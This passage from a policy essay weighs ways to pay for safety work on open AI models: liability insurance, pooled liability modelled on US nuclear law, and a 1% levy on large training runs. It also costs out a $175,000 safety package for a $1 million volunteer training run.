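Lawmakers could require developers to insure against the harm their models cause. Insurers would then charge careful developers less, in theory, and victims could collect from the insurer even if the developer couldn't pay. But an insurer has to estimate how likely a disaster is, such as a model causing $1 billion in damage.

If the chance is 1 in 100,000 a year: $10,000 a year

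If the chance is 1 in 1,000 a year: $1 million a year

Both figures are only expected losses, before the insurer adds its costs and profit, and nobody has the data to choose between them. One flaw in a popular model could also produce thousands of claims at once, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time. So an insurer might charge for the worst case or refuse to cover disasters.

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Since 1957, the law has required nuclear plant operators to buy private insurance and has limited their total liability. Later changes require all operators to contribute if an accident costs more than the responsible operator's insurance covers. Large AI developers could share risk this way. The scheme would be hard to extend to volunteers, because an open model may have thousands of unknown operators instead of the single licensed operator of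 a nuclear plant.

With a levy, nobody has to set a price for each model. Tan and colleagues compare AI to lighthouses, which some ports paid for by charging shipowners "light dues". They think AI could end up with a similar system and that much would depend on who collected the dues. New York's RAISE Act already requires large developers to pay for the office that supervises them.

A government could charge developers 1% of the computing cost of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Meta would have owed about $500,000 for Llama 3.1 405B, which cost about $50 million in computing. A developer could avoid the charge by training abroad, unless the charge applied to every large model sold in the country. Developers might also object to paying for rivals' safety work, though they would benefit from it, because an accident with any open model could lead to restrictions on all of them.

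### The safety budget for a $1 million community run

At $2 per chip-hour and the usual speed, $1 million buys 500,000 chip-hours, or about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. That is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on 1.7 trillion tokens, a somewhat longer run than Covenant-72B's. The table shows estimates of what a basic safety package would add to the cost. The hours and wages are assumptions, and the computing costs are scaled from the experiments described earlier.

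| Safety work | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training text | An existing biology filter, at EleutherAI's speed | $18,000 |
| Refusal training | Public examples, and 200 hours of an engineer's time at $100 | $20,000 |
| Public safety tests | One day on eight chips at the higher price | $3,000 |
| Tests of altered versions | 20 fine-tuning attacks at $700 each | $14,000 |
| Expert tests in biology and hacking | 400 hours at $150 | $60,000 |
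| Answering reports for a year | Half of a $120,000 salary | $60,000 |
| Total | | $175,000 |

The package would add 17.5% to the cost of the run. Computing accounts for $35,000 of the package's cost, and the rest pays for people's work. If a volunteer answered the reports, the total would fall to $115,000, and if the experts charged twice as much, it would rise to $235,000. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss were far more thorough than 400 hours of work would allow, so this package might miss a danger that a large company would find.

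| Proposal | Volunteers pay | Taxpayers pay | Large developers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public funding | $0 | $175,000 | $0 |
| Free public testing | $98,000 | $77,000 | $0 |
| 1% levy | $0 | $0 | $175,000 |

The levy on Llama 3.1 405B alone would pay for almost three such packages. Free testing would cost taxpayers less than half as much as full funding, but the volunteers would still have to pay for the filter, the refusal training and the person who answers reports. They would also have to buy the filter before training, when they might not yet have raised the whole $1 million. Under public funding or the levy, the volunteers would need to incorporate or find a host institution to receive the grant, as EleutherAI's members eventually did.

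A project funded by tokens might not need outside money for safety. Bittensor gives miners 41% of a subnet's new tokens and the subnet's owner 18%. If the miners' share were worth the $1 million of computing they supplied, the owner's share would be worth about $440,000. The whole safety package would cost about 40% of the owner's share, which would also have to cover staff.
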